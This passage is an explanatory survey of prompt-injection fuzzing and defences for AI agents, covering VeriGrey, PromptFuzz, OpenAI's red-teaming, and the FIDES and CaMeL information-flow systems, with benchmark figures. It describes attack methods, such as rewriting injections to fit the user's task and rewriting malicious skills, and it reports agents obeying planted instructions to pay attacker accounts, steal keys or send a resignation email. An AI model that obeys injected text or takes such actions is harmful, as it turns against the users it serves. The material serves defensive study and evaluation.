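AgentVigil is a black-box fuzzer because it uses only the outcome of a run. Conventional greybox fuzzers get more information from branch coverage. They keep any input that makes the program take a branch no earlier input took, because in ordinary software a new branch usually means new behaviour.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VeriGrey* that branch coverage is a poor guide for fuzzing agents because the important decisions happen inside the model. The code around the model repeats the same loop whatever the model decides. The invoice assistant runs the same lines whether it pays the supplier or the attacker, so a fuzzer guided by branch coverage would treat the two runs as identical.

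VeriGrey uses sequences of tool calls instead. It wraps each tool in a small piece of code that logs the tool's name and arguments and then runs the tool as usual. When an injection fails but produces a new sequence, VeriGrey keeps the injection as a seed. It gives the seed one extra variation if the agent called a new tool, another if the agent went from one tool to another in a new order, and another if the whole sequence was new.

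Suppose the assistant normally reads the invoice and makes the payment. One injection leads it to search the user's contacts before paying, but it never sends any mail. AgentVigil would record only that the attack failed. VeriGrey would also record that the injection changed the assistant's behaviour, and would try more variations of that injection.

VeriGrey also changes how variations are written. It gives a language model the user's task, the failed injection and the resulting tool calls, and asks for a version that fits the task better. Zhang and colleagues call this context bridging. They reason that developers have trained recent models to ignore requests unrelated to the user's task.

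### VeriGrey on AgentDojo

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. Each search averaged about nine attacker goals. They measured the share of goals that the agent carried out at least once. A goal carried out once in 100 runs counts the same as one carried out every time, so these figures aren't comparable with ordinary attack success rates.

| Model | Black-box baseline | VeriGrey | Difference in percentage points |
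|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

The abstract's "33% additional efficacy" is the gap of 33 percentage points for GPT-4.1, the best of the three results. In relative terms, VeriGrey reached almost twice as many goals. The table is less useful for comparing the models' resistance, because each model also wrote the injections used against it. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have resisted well partly because it was worse at writing injections.

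AgentVigil's code wasn't public, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple black-box fuzzer inspired by it to use as the baseline. Their version keeps every variation and varies each seed once, without AgentVigil's tree search. It also starts from a single standard template instead of a large collection, and most of AgentVigil's success came from its starting collection. A comparison with the real AgentVigil might well show a smaller gap.

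Without feedback from tool calls, VeriGrey reached 59.6% of goals with GPT-4.1, a loss of 11.1 points. Without context bridging, it reached 44.0%. The paper reports this as a loss of 25.8 points, but its own figures give 26.7. Better-written injections therefore account for most of the improvement, much as AgentFuzz owed most of its results to its first generated requests.

Feedback mattered most for the hardest goals, where removing it halved the rate, from 43.3% to 21.6%. For easy goals, the rate fell only from 88.1% to 79.1%. A goal that takes many steps gives the fuzzer more partial progress to detect, which may explain the difference.

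### Tests on Gemini CLI and OpenClaw

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent, which runs commands on a programmer's computer. Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix a real bug and then check the result with an outside security scanner, which they assumed an attacker controlled. They wrote ten goals for the attacker, such as stealing a key or changing a system file. VeriGrey achieved nine of them, and the baseline achieved six.

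The remaining goal required the agent to install a missing program first, and it never did. Gemini CLI often tried to follow VeriGrey's injected instructions for this goal, but the oracle recorded these runs as failed attacks because the agent couldn't complete them.

The experiment used only one user task, and Zhang and colleagues let the agent act without asking for approval. A programmer who reviews each command might stop some of these attacks.

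OpenClaw is a personal assistant that users extend with "skills", packages of code and instructions that anyone can publish. From 74 published skills that security scanners had flagged, Zhang and colleagues chose 10 whose malicious behaviour would show up in a record of the agent's actions. OpenClaw carried out the malicious instructions in only 1 of the 10 skills as published, whichever of three models it used. VeriGrey rewrote the skills, with up to 20 runs for each. OpenClaw then carried out the instructions in all 10 with the model Kimi K2.5, in 9 with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 8 with GPT-5.2.

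Ten skills are too few to give a precise success rate, particularly since all ten had effects that were easy to observe. But the increase from 1 success to between 8 and 10 is too large to dismiss. OpenClaw's resistance to the published skills was very weak evidence of how it would respond to a more persistent attacker.

### Fuzzing browser agents

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for the user. Testing one takes extra work because pages can contain content the user may never see, such as code comments and text hidden by styling. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*, therefore runs the whole fuzzing loop inside a real browser. The fuzzer generates a page, opens it in a fresh tab and starts the agent. Each page contains a link the user did not ask the agent to click, and the oracle reports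 a successful attack if the agent clicks it.

A click is a clear signal, so this oracle should raise very few false alarms. But it only checks for clicks, so it can miss a lot, including false statements that an injection adds to a page summary. Cohen rates page summaries among the riskiest features of AI browsers because an injection can mislead users who trust them.

Cohen also writes in the abstract that even the best AI browsers fail in 58–74% of cases by the tenth round of fuzzing. In the body of the paper, Cohen labels those figures "illustrative" and "projected" and says the test agent was an in-house simulation, so they are not evidence about any real browser.

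Wang, Siu and colleagues ran a small test with a working web agent. They put one of AgentVigil's injections in a customer review on a local copy of a shopping site, then asked the agent to find reviews that mentioned a particular feature. The injection led the agent to open web addresses the attacker had chosen.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester runs the invoice assistant 300 times on different hostile invoices, and the oracle never reports a failure. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

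A failure rate of 1% is still high when an attacker can easily make many attempts. Someone who sent 500 such invoices would expect about five to succeed and would have a 99% chance of at least one success.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester ran 30 invoices ten times each, the 300 runs would contain only 30 different attacks, and counting them as 30 runs gives an upper bound of nearly 10%. The calculation also assumes that every invoice comes from the same source and is produced by the same method. The bound therefore applies only to future invoices produced that way, and an attacker has no reason to follow the same method.

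The VeriGrey experiments show that a less effective fuzzer can make a defence look much stronger than it is. One defence they tested repeats the user's request after every tool call to remind the model what it should be doing. With this defence on GPT-4.1, the baseline fuzzer achieved 17.4% of the attacker's goals on a sample of 31 user tasks, while VeriGrey achieved 65.2% on the same tasks with the same maximum number of runs.

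A fuzzing campaign also breaks the assumption of independence, because each variation depends on earlier results. Campaigns often make few attempts per goal too. VeriGrey's 100 runs come to about 11 for each of the attacker's goals, and even 11 independent clean runs would leave an upper bound of 24%.

A fuzzer is better suited to finding failures than to estimating how common they are, which calls for a separate test. For that test, the tester should fix the method for generating attacks in advance, draw a fresh sample and set it aside until the final test. The resulting bound on the failure rate is valid only for attacks generated by that method.

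### Estimating undiscovered behaviour

The 1% bound also doesn't account for harmful actions that the oracle fails to detect. The Good–Turing estimate gives some idea of how much behaviour a test has yet to reveal. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they haven't caught before. Marcel Böhme, one of VeriGrey's authors, has adapted it to software fuzzing by treating each distinct program behaviour as a species.

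The tester can estimate the chance that the next run will produce a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the total number of runs. If 300 runs of the invoice assistant produced 12 sequences of tool calls that appeared only once, the chance of a new sequence on the next run is about 12/300, or 4%. If every sequence had appeared many times, the estimate would be zero, and the tester could reasonably conclude that more runs of the same kind would reveal little.

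The 4% is the estimated share of future runs that would show behaviour the tester has had no chance to inspect. It isn't an estimate of the failure rate, because most new behaviour is harmless. Like the bound on failures, it holds only if future inputs are drawn in the same way as the tested ones. A fuzzer that keeps adding seeds changes the odds of each input as it runs, and this can distort the estimate.

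VeriGrey records the tool sequences needed for such an estimate, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. They would first have to decide when two sequences count as the same. If a slightly different subject line in an email makes a sequence new, almost every run will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. If only the names of the tools matter, a payment to the supplier and a payment to the attacker will count as the same behaviour.

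### Turning findings into defences

A developer can keep each successful injection as a regression test and run it several times before every release, because the model may respond differently each time. If an attack works in one run out of ten, the developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Zhang and colleagues also suggest adding the stored injections to the training data for detectors, and using the unsafe behaviour they reveal to design better policies.

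Another option is to retrain the model on attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Yu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, training it on 1,940 examples that mixed prompt injections with ordinary tasks. Afterwards, the best of their original hand-written attacks succeeded against fewer than 5% of the defensive prompts in their test. But when they ran PromptFuzz again on the retrained model, it got past more than 40% of those prompts, down from at least 93% before retraining. The model had clearly improved, but a regression test with the old attacks would have made the improvement look much larger.

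Yu and colleagues also submitted the most successful injections to two commercial detection services. The services missed at most 5% of those PromptFuzz had found against the original model, but between 40% and 90% of those it found against the retrained one. Each group had only 20 injections, so the percentages are rough. Yu and colleagues suggest that the stronger model forced the search towards less obvious attacks, which the detectors were worse at recognising. A developer who retrains a model should therefore retest the detector.

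OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for a commercial web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it when it succeeded. Before settling on an attack, the model can try a draft in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the draft and try again. OpenAI's attacker therefore has more information than outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

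In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks like these and gave the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the findings to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The post gives no success rates before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

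In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated attacker for its models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a familiar loop in which GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the response, drops what fails and develops what works. The main difference is that OpenAI trains GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, rewarding the attacker when it causes a failure and the defenders when they resist, so both improve.

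According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol and claims that the model failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, on a benchmark of direct prompt injection. That reduction could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, and the difference matters to a company deciding whether to let an agent make payments. If OpenAI uses "direct" in the usual sense, the benchmark doesn't cover instructions hidden in an invoice.

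## How FIDES follows untrusted data while an agent runs

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) labels the data an agent handles and uses the labels to decide whether each tool call may go ahead. Because it does this during the run, the decision can depend on where a value, such as an account number, came from. "Deterministic" means that the same labels and policy always produce the same decision. Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed the system at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

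### Labels and how they combine

The method dates back to 1976, when the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed arranging security labels in a lattice. In a lattice, any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers both. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels.

An integrity label marks data as untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it, and as trusted otherwise. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and in the simplest version is either public or secret. When labels are joined (⊔), trusted and untrusted give untrusted, and public and secret give secret, so an output takes the least trusted and most secret labels among its inputs.

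A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers. The join of two such labels keeps only the names that appear on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read a contract, and Ben and Carla may read an invoice, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

Kenneth Biba published the matching rules for integrity in 1977. A program that reads data of lower integrity drops to that level, and a program can't write to anything above its own level. Narisetty and colleagues apply these rules to agents. A model that has read untrusted data may not authorise a high-integrity action, such as a payment, even if the data contained no attack.

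### What FIDES labels and checks

FIDES normally labels the system prompt and the user's request as trusted and public. When a tool returns data, FIDES can attach one label to the whole result or a separate label to each field, so an email's timestamp can be labelled trusted even if its body isn't.

Nobody can reliably trace how one sentence in a prompt affects a language model's reply, so FIDES treats every part of the reply as possibly affected by everything in the prompt. It labels the reply with the join of all the labels in the conversation so far. It labels a tool's result with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.

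Before each tool call, a policy check compares these labels with the rules for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first covers consequential actions, such as payments. It allows a call only if

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(argument n) = trusted

where ℓ(call) is the label on the decision to make the call. The second covers tools that send information, and it requires every recipient to be on the list of permitted readers.

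The second policy limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent one. A command in the invoice to forward the user's other mail to an outside address would fail, because that address isn't among the mail's permitted readers. Under this policy alone, an injection could still make the assistant send people things they are already allowed to see.

### Why one email blocks everything after it

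If the assistant uses labels but no other part of FIDES, reading the untrusted invoice makes the conversation untrusted too. Every later tool call gets the same label, so the policy check blocks the payment even if the invoice is legitimate.

This is over-tainting. The labels are correct in that the invoice could have influenced the payment, but if a check blocks every payment after the assistant has read an email, the assistant is useless for paying bills.

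In AgentDojo, with no attacks, an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, but only 37.5% when Costa and colleagues added labels and policy checks. In the Slack setting, the rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. It didn't fall in the travel setting, because the policy allows many of the tools there to run after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as no confidential information leaks.

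### Hiding untrusted text from the main model

FIDES reduces over-tainting by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. The idea comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. In 2023, he proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The first plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a second model that has no tools. Program code stores the second model's answers in variables, which the first model can use by name without seeing their contents.

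FIDES hides data only when its label is more restrictive than the conversation's current label. Trusted fields remain visible, so the main model can see more than it would if every tool result were hidden in a variable.

The main model can query the isolated model about a variable, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. The main model can also open a variable to bring its contents into the conversation, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

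### The invoice, step by step

The user asks the assistant to pay an invoice that came by email. The table shows the labels throughout the task, first with tracking alone and then with hiding.

| Step | Tracking alone | Tracking with hiding |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Call to read the email | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Text of the invoice | Untrusted, readable by user and sender | The same label, but stored in a variable |
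| Main model's conversation afterwards | Untrusted, readable by user and sender | Trusted, public |
| Account number and amount | Untrusted, read by the main model | Untrusted, extracted by the isolated model into variables |
| Decision to make the payment call | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Arguments of the payment call | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Result if the policy checks the call and its arguments | Refused | Refused |
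| Result if the policy checks only the call | Refused | Allowed |

The assistant can pay the invoice only with both hiding and the looser policy in the last row, which Costa and colleagues used for payments in their AgentDojo experiments.

Hiding untrusted data from the main model works well against an added command. The main model never receives the command to forward mail, and the isolated model receives it but has no mail tool. At worst, the command can make the isolated model return a false value, such as the attacker's account number in place of the one printed on the invoice.

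The looser policy does not block false values. The main model issued the payment call on the user's instructions, so the call is trusted, and the check ignores the untrusted account number. Under the stricter policy, FIDES would block the payment, but it would also block payments to any genuine supplier whose account number came from an email.

A better policy would set a separate rule for each argument. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. For the invoice, the developer could require a trusted account number, which the assistant would have to get from the company's supplier records, but accept the untrusted amount in the email. This would stop the money from going to a stranger, although a supplier could still overcharge.

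Hiding also helps with the remark about urgency, since the main model chooses between a scheduled and an instant transfer without reading it. The totals function is less secure. If the developer assumes adding up numbers is harmless and sets no policy for the function, text from the invoice can still reach it through a variable and run as code. To prevent this, the developer has to identify the function as a sink and check its arguments.

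### Letting some information through

Hiding the email from the main model isn't enough when the next step depends on what the email says. When the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice today only if it is overdue, the main model has to find out whether it is overdue. Such tasks, which Costa and colleagues call data-dependent, make up more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks.

For these tasks, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list, and it adds that type to the answer's label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would refuse untrusted free text. Treating untrusted data as trusted enough for a particular use is called endorsement.

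A yes or no answer is too short to contain an injected command, but an attacker can still cause harm by influencing which answer is given. If the main model's question is whether the invoice needs immediate payment, the remark about urgency can produce a "yes", and the assistant may then choose the transfer that the user can't cancel.

The labels also don't record how many answers the main model has read, because joining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label. A policy that allows one bit at a time therefore doesn't necessarily limit the total to one bit, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. This is harder to exploit because the attacker doesn't choose the questions. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of the version they tested on AgentDojo because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them, so the results provide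 little evidence about how safe they are.

Declassification, the equivalent for secrets, permits a release that the confidentiality label would otherwise forbid. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a contract to a new lawyer who isn't on the contract's list of readers. One of the AgentDojo policies allows the message if the decision to send it is trusted, on the assumption that the user intended the release. The same policy blocks the message if the assistant has read an untrusted email into its conversation.

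A person can also endorse an action by approving it. This lets almost any blocked task go ahead, but it depends on the person noticing when something is wrong. A genuine invoice and a fraudulent one carry the same label, so both would trigger the same request for approval. Narisetty and colleagues warn that users who see many requests tire of them and that attackers can target the person who approves. Approval would protect the payment only if the user compared the account number with one she already had.

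### Attack results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues kept AgentDojo's pairing of user and injection tasks. They attacked only GPT-4o, using a version of AgentDojo's standard attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools, and averaged the results over five runs.

The table shows how many injections succeeded according to the benchmark. The numbers in brackets show how many were left after the researchers' manual review. In the "Hide everything" version, the main model can't look inside variables or question an isolated model about them.

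| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 160 (152) | 20 (0) |
| Hide everything | 12 (0) | 14 (0) |
| FIDES | 23 (21) | 3 (0) |
| Tool filtering | 25 (20) | not tested |

FIDES needs its policy checks to reduce successful attacks to zero. Without them, it did about as well as tool filtering, the AgentDojo defence that withholds tools the task doesn't need. Some attacks still succeeded because nothing stopped the main model from opening an untrusted variable and then continuing as usual.

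The manual review removed some attack successes that were plainly errors. In one, the benchmark counted an attempted call as a success even though the policy had blocked it. Other removals are debatable. Costa and colleagues discounted an injection that made the travel assistant recommend a particular place, because it changed only the text of the answer and not the agent's actions. But that recommendation was the attacker's goal. FIDES labels such text as untrusted, and an interface could display that label, but FIDES doesn't prevent the false recommendation.

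The labelling method is a bigger reason for caution. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task in the benchmark targeted it. In effect, they labelled the data knowing where the attacks would be. This is a fair way to test the policy checks, but the zero can't include failures caused by missing or mistaken labels.

The attacks were also fixed in advance, which matters less for a label check than for a detector, because rewording an injection doesn't make an untrusted email trusted. An attacker would do better to look for harmful actions that the policy allows, such as paying the wrong account. *A2M* (2026) reports an outside test of a FIDES-style configuration, not the original system. Between 11% and 23% of attacks on the model GLM-4.6 still succeeded, depending on the attacker's goal.

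### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues measured utility with GPT-4o and the early OpenAI reasoning model o1, both now old. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the averages weight each setting equally.

| Model and setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
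| GPT-4o, travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o, banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o, average | 84% | 42% | 50% |
| o1, workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| o1, travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| o1, banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| o1, Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| o1, average | 84% | 44% | 61% |

Hiding data in variables recovered 8 percentage points of utility with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, the better model, which also used variables better. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or read data it didn't need, which is probably why FIDES did badly in the travel setting.

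The paper also reports that FIDES reduces utility by only 6.3%, but that figure is for o1 with the policy checks switched off. With the checks on, which the protection requires, utility with o1 is 61%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, a loss of about 23 points. The loss with GPT-4o is about 34 points.

A better model won't recover all of that, because many of the failures were intended, particularly in banking, where several tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES is supposed to prevent the agent from doing so if the file is untrusted.

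Some successes were lucky. In one task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the trusted dates and amounts but never opened the untrusted descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted the task as completed, although the agent had ignored much of the evidence.

With GPT-4o, FIDES's average utility stayed at about 50% when attacks were present, while the unprotected agent's fell from 84% to 72%. When FIDES blocks a call, it reports the refusal to the model, which can then continue with the rest of the task.

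### How RTBAS passes on fewer labels

*RTBAS* (2025) presents another way to reduce over-tainting. FIDES treats everything the model has read as affecting its next decision, whereas RTBAS tries to identify which parts matter. It uses a language model as a judge and a second screener based on the model's attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. RTBAS then passes on only the labels from the relevant parts and redacts the rest.

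If the screener wrongly marks the invoice as irrelevant to a payment, RTBAS redacts it from the model's input, so the invoice can't influence the payment without passing on its label. This kind of mistake should make the agent less useful but not less secure.

RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies, with less than a 2% loss of utility under attack. FIDES was tested in a different set-up with different policies, so its much larger loss of utility is not directly comparable. Neither system's results count harmful actions that its policies permit as violations. RTBAS also asks the user to confirm some actions, as does CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading untrusted data.

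### Who assigns the first label

All of this depends on the first label being right. If the email tool labels the invoice as trusted, FIDES will carry that label correctly through every step and then approve whatever the model does in response to instructions in the invoice.

Some labels are easy to infer from existing records. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although they note that someone may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can also authenticate a sender's address, but this only establishes where a message came from. A genuine supplier can forward a document that somebody else wrote, or lose control of its email account.

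The FIDES paper also suggests that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a prompt-injection detector has cleared it. That would recover a lot of utility, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the detector. If the detector missed an injection, the attacker's text would be labelled trusted, and the policy check would not block the actions that followed from it.

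A user can make the same mistake. If she copies the invoice from her inbox and pastes it into the chat, the text arrives as part of her request, which FIDES assumes is trusted. The main model reads it in full and the conversation keeps its trusted label. Narisetty and colleagues credit Willison with pointing out this weakness. Labelling the whole message as untrusted wouldn't help much, because the user's request would then be untrusted too. The interface would need to separate the request from the pasted text, perhaps with a separate box for documents.

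A more ordinary problem is that developers can forget to label a tool. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced a version of FIDES for developers, warns that the software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Forgetting to label the email tool would therefore silently turn off the protection for every invoice.

Microsoft's documentation describes a safer rule, which treats an unlabelled tool's output as untrusted and public by default. The assistant would then refuse the payment, and the developer would soon notice. However, this default is safe only for integrity. If the developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, their contents count as public, and the confidentiality check won't stop them from being sent out. The documentation also describes individual pieces of content without a label as trusted and public by default,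 so a developer needs to test which rule applies to each source.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft released its version of FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. Developers had to switch it on. According to the documentation, it worked only in Python, with a .NET version planned. Microsoft doesn't report how many developers use it or how often it blocks attacks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the original FIDES paper among work that had not yet passed peer review.

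The released version hides untrusted tool results by default, and developers can turn this off to let the main model read the original text. The labels and policy checks still apply, but over-tainting then returns in full. Once an untrusted document enters the conversation, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the document, which Microsoft lists as a limitation.

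Developers can choose whether a violation blocks the tool call or asks the user for approval. The approval request names the tool and the label that caused the violation, but Microsoft acknowledges that the request doesn't show the full reasoning behind the block. For the invoice, "untrusted data" would be a poor explanation unless the user also saw which account number came from the email.

FIDES also has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. Before turning the policies on, a developer can use this mode to find out how many legitimate tasks they would stop. Given the AgentDojo results, that seems well worth doing.

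### Leaks without an injection

An agent can disclose private information even if nobody injects an instruction. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that handle messages from other people. The attacker sends a normal-looking request, such as an invitation to fill in part of a shared document, and the assistant doesn't recognise it as a request for private data.

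One defence tested was a carefully written prompt that told the assistant to check identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. The attacks still extracted 44–76% of the sensitive items. The rules were strict, but the model decided when they applied, and the attacker could influence that decision.

Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal, which runs the check in program code when the assistant writes or shares something. It takes its labels from records of who owns the data. With FlowSeal, 0–3.3% of sensitive items leaked, and the assistant completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences. These results support using confidentiality labels even where injection isn't the main concern.

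The paper is less reliable on FIDES, which the researchers didn't test. They write that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement, but Costa and colleagues describe a deterministic policy engine outside the model. FlowSeal itself depends on a model when tainted information might be about to leave. A separate model checks whether the proposed output reveals any of that information, and a mistake can cause a leak.

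One of the attacks does involve a limit that Costa and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker gives the assistant a list of true and false records about someone and asks it to delete the false ones. The assistant never writes down a secret, but the remaining records show which ones are true. FIDES's formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers secrets in the data the agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. They decided against a stronger guarantee because it would essentially mean forbidding the agent, once it had read something secret, from taking any action an outsider could observe.

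## How CaMeL fixes the plan before reading untrusted data

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") makes an agent settle its plan before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented the Google DeepMind system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

In CaMeL, a planning model writes every step at the start as a computer program, which ordinary software then runs. The main model in FIDES instead picks its next step after each tool result, even when it can't read the untrusted parts.

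### Why isolating the untrusted text isn't enough

Like FIDES, CaMeL sends untrusted text to an isolated model that has no tools. Willison had proposed this arrangement. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he credits the CaMeL team with finding a flaw in it.

In the CaMeL paper's example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the isolated model return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, much as FIDES's looser policy allows a payment to a false account number.

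CaMeL records where each value came from. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. When the program needs a fact from an email or a file, it calls the isolated model and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.

A custom interpreter runs the program and makes every tool call. It gives each value a capability that records the value's sources and permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their sources. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that checks the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and returns a reason.

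### The invoice as a program

For the invoice task, the planning model might write this:

```
email = get_latest_email("invoice")
account = ask_isolated_model("Find the account number", email, AccountNumber)
amount = ask_isolated_model("Find the total due", email, Amount)
note = "Invoice payment"
schedule_transfer(account, amount, note)
```

The interpreter would keep the following record, assuming that the email tool lists the user and the sender as permitted readers.

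| Value | Where it came from | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email` | The inbox | No | User and sender |
| `account` | The isolated model's answer, derived from `email` | No | User and sender |
| `amount` | The isolated model's answer, derived from `email` | No | User and sender |
| `note` | The program itself | Yes | Anyone |

The decision to call `schedule_transfer` is part of the program, so it depends only on the user's request. The lists of permitted readers serve the same purpose as in FIDES.

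The design may also help with privacy. Willison points out that the planning model never receives the email, so a company could plan with a powerful cloud model and run a smaller, isolated model on the user's machine.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee, control-flow integrity, in terms of a control-flow plan. This plan is a program, written in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a branch.

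An agent is "CaMeL-secure" under a set of policies S if it has control-flow integrity and enforces S on every tool call. If S is empty, the definition places no limits on the values in a call.

This guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy, the tools labelling their output correctly and the interpreter tracking every dependency. Nobody has proved the last of these for CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that FIDES has a security theorem for its fixed agent loop, while CaMeL, whose planner can write many different programs, has no comparable theorem. The CaMeL team calls formal proof an important direction for future work.

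A plan can also be too broad to give much protection, even if it is fixed before the agent reads untrusted data. In AgentDojo's banking setting, one task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with its policies off, the planning model sometimes wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named. Attacks succeeded this way in two runs.

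### How the attacks on the invoice fare

The command to forward the user's mail can't add a step to the program. The planning model finishes writing it before the assistant opens the email. The isolated model can only return an account number and an amount, and the interpreter calls only the tools in the program.

Garby and colleagues estimated how much of CaMeL's protection comes from fixing the plan in advance. They sorted the 144 pairs of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking setting by whether the plan for the user's task could be enough to carry out the attack. In 97 pairs, the plan wasn't enough because the attack needed a tool call or a file that the plan would never include. In the other 47, the attacker might succeed by changing values in an otherwise normal plan.

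The invoice with a false account number belongs in the second group. The program is correct, the isolated model copies the number correctly, and `schedule_transfer` sends the money to the attacker. Only a policy or the user can stop the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule, which forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. Like the strict policy in FIDES, this rule would also block payment of the genuine invoice.

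As in FIDES, the remedy is to get the account number from a trusted source. If the user names the supplier, the planning model can replace the program's second line with a lookup in the company's supplier records.

The same weakness appeared in the CaMeL team's own tests, where, according to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded. In one, the agent made a payment by following instructions in a document, which the team considers outside CaMeL's threat model. In the other, a travel task, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's check wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

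As in FIDES, the remark about urgency can't influence this program's choice of transfer, because it never reaches the planning model. The totals function also remains unsafe unless the developer fixes it or sets a policy for it.

### Tasks completed and tokens used

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Model providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, so CaMeL would usually cost more to run.

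Seven percentage points is a small loss for this much protection, but the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the policies. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks off and then on. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Model and condition | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no attack | 66.7% | 37.5% |
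| GPT-5.2, under attack | 71.1% | 30.0% |
| MiMo-v2.5, no attack | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5, under attack | 72.2% | 41.5% |

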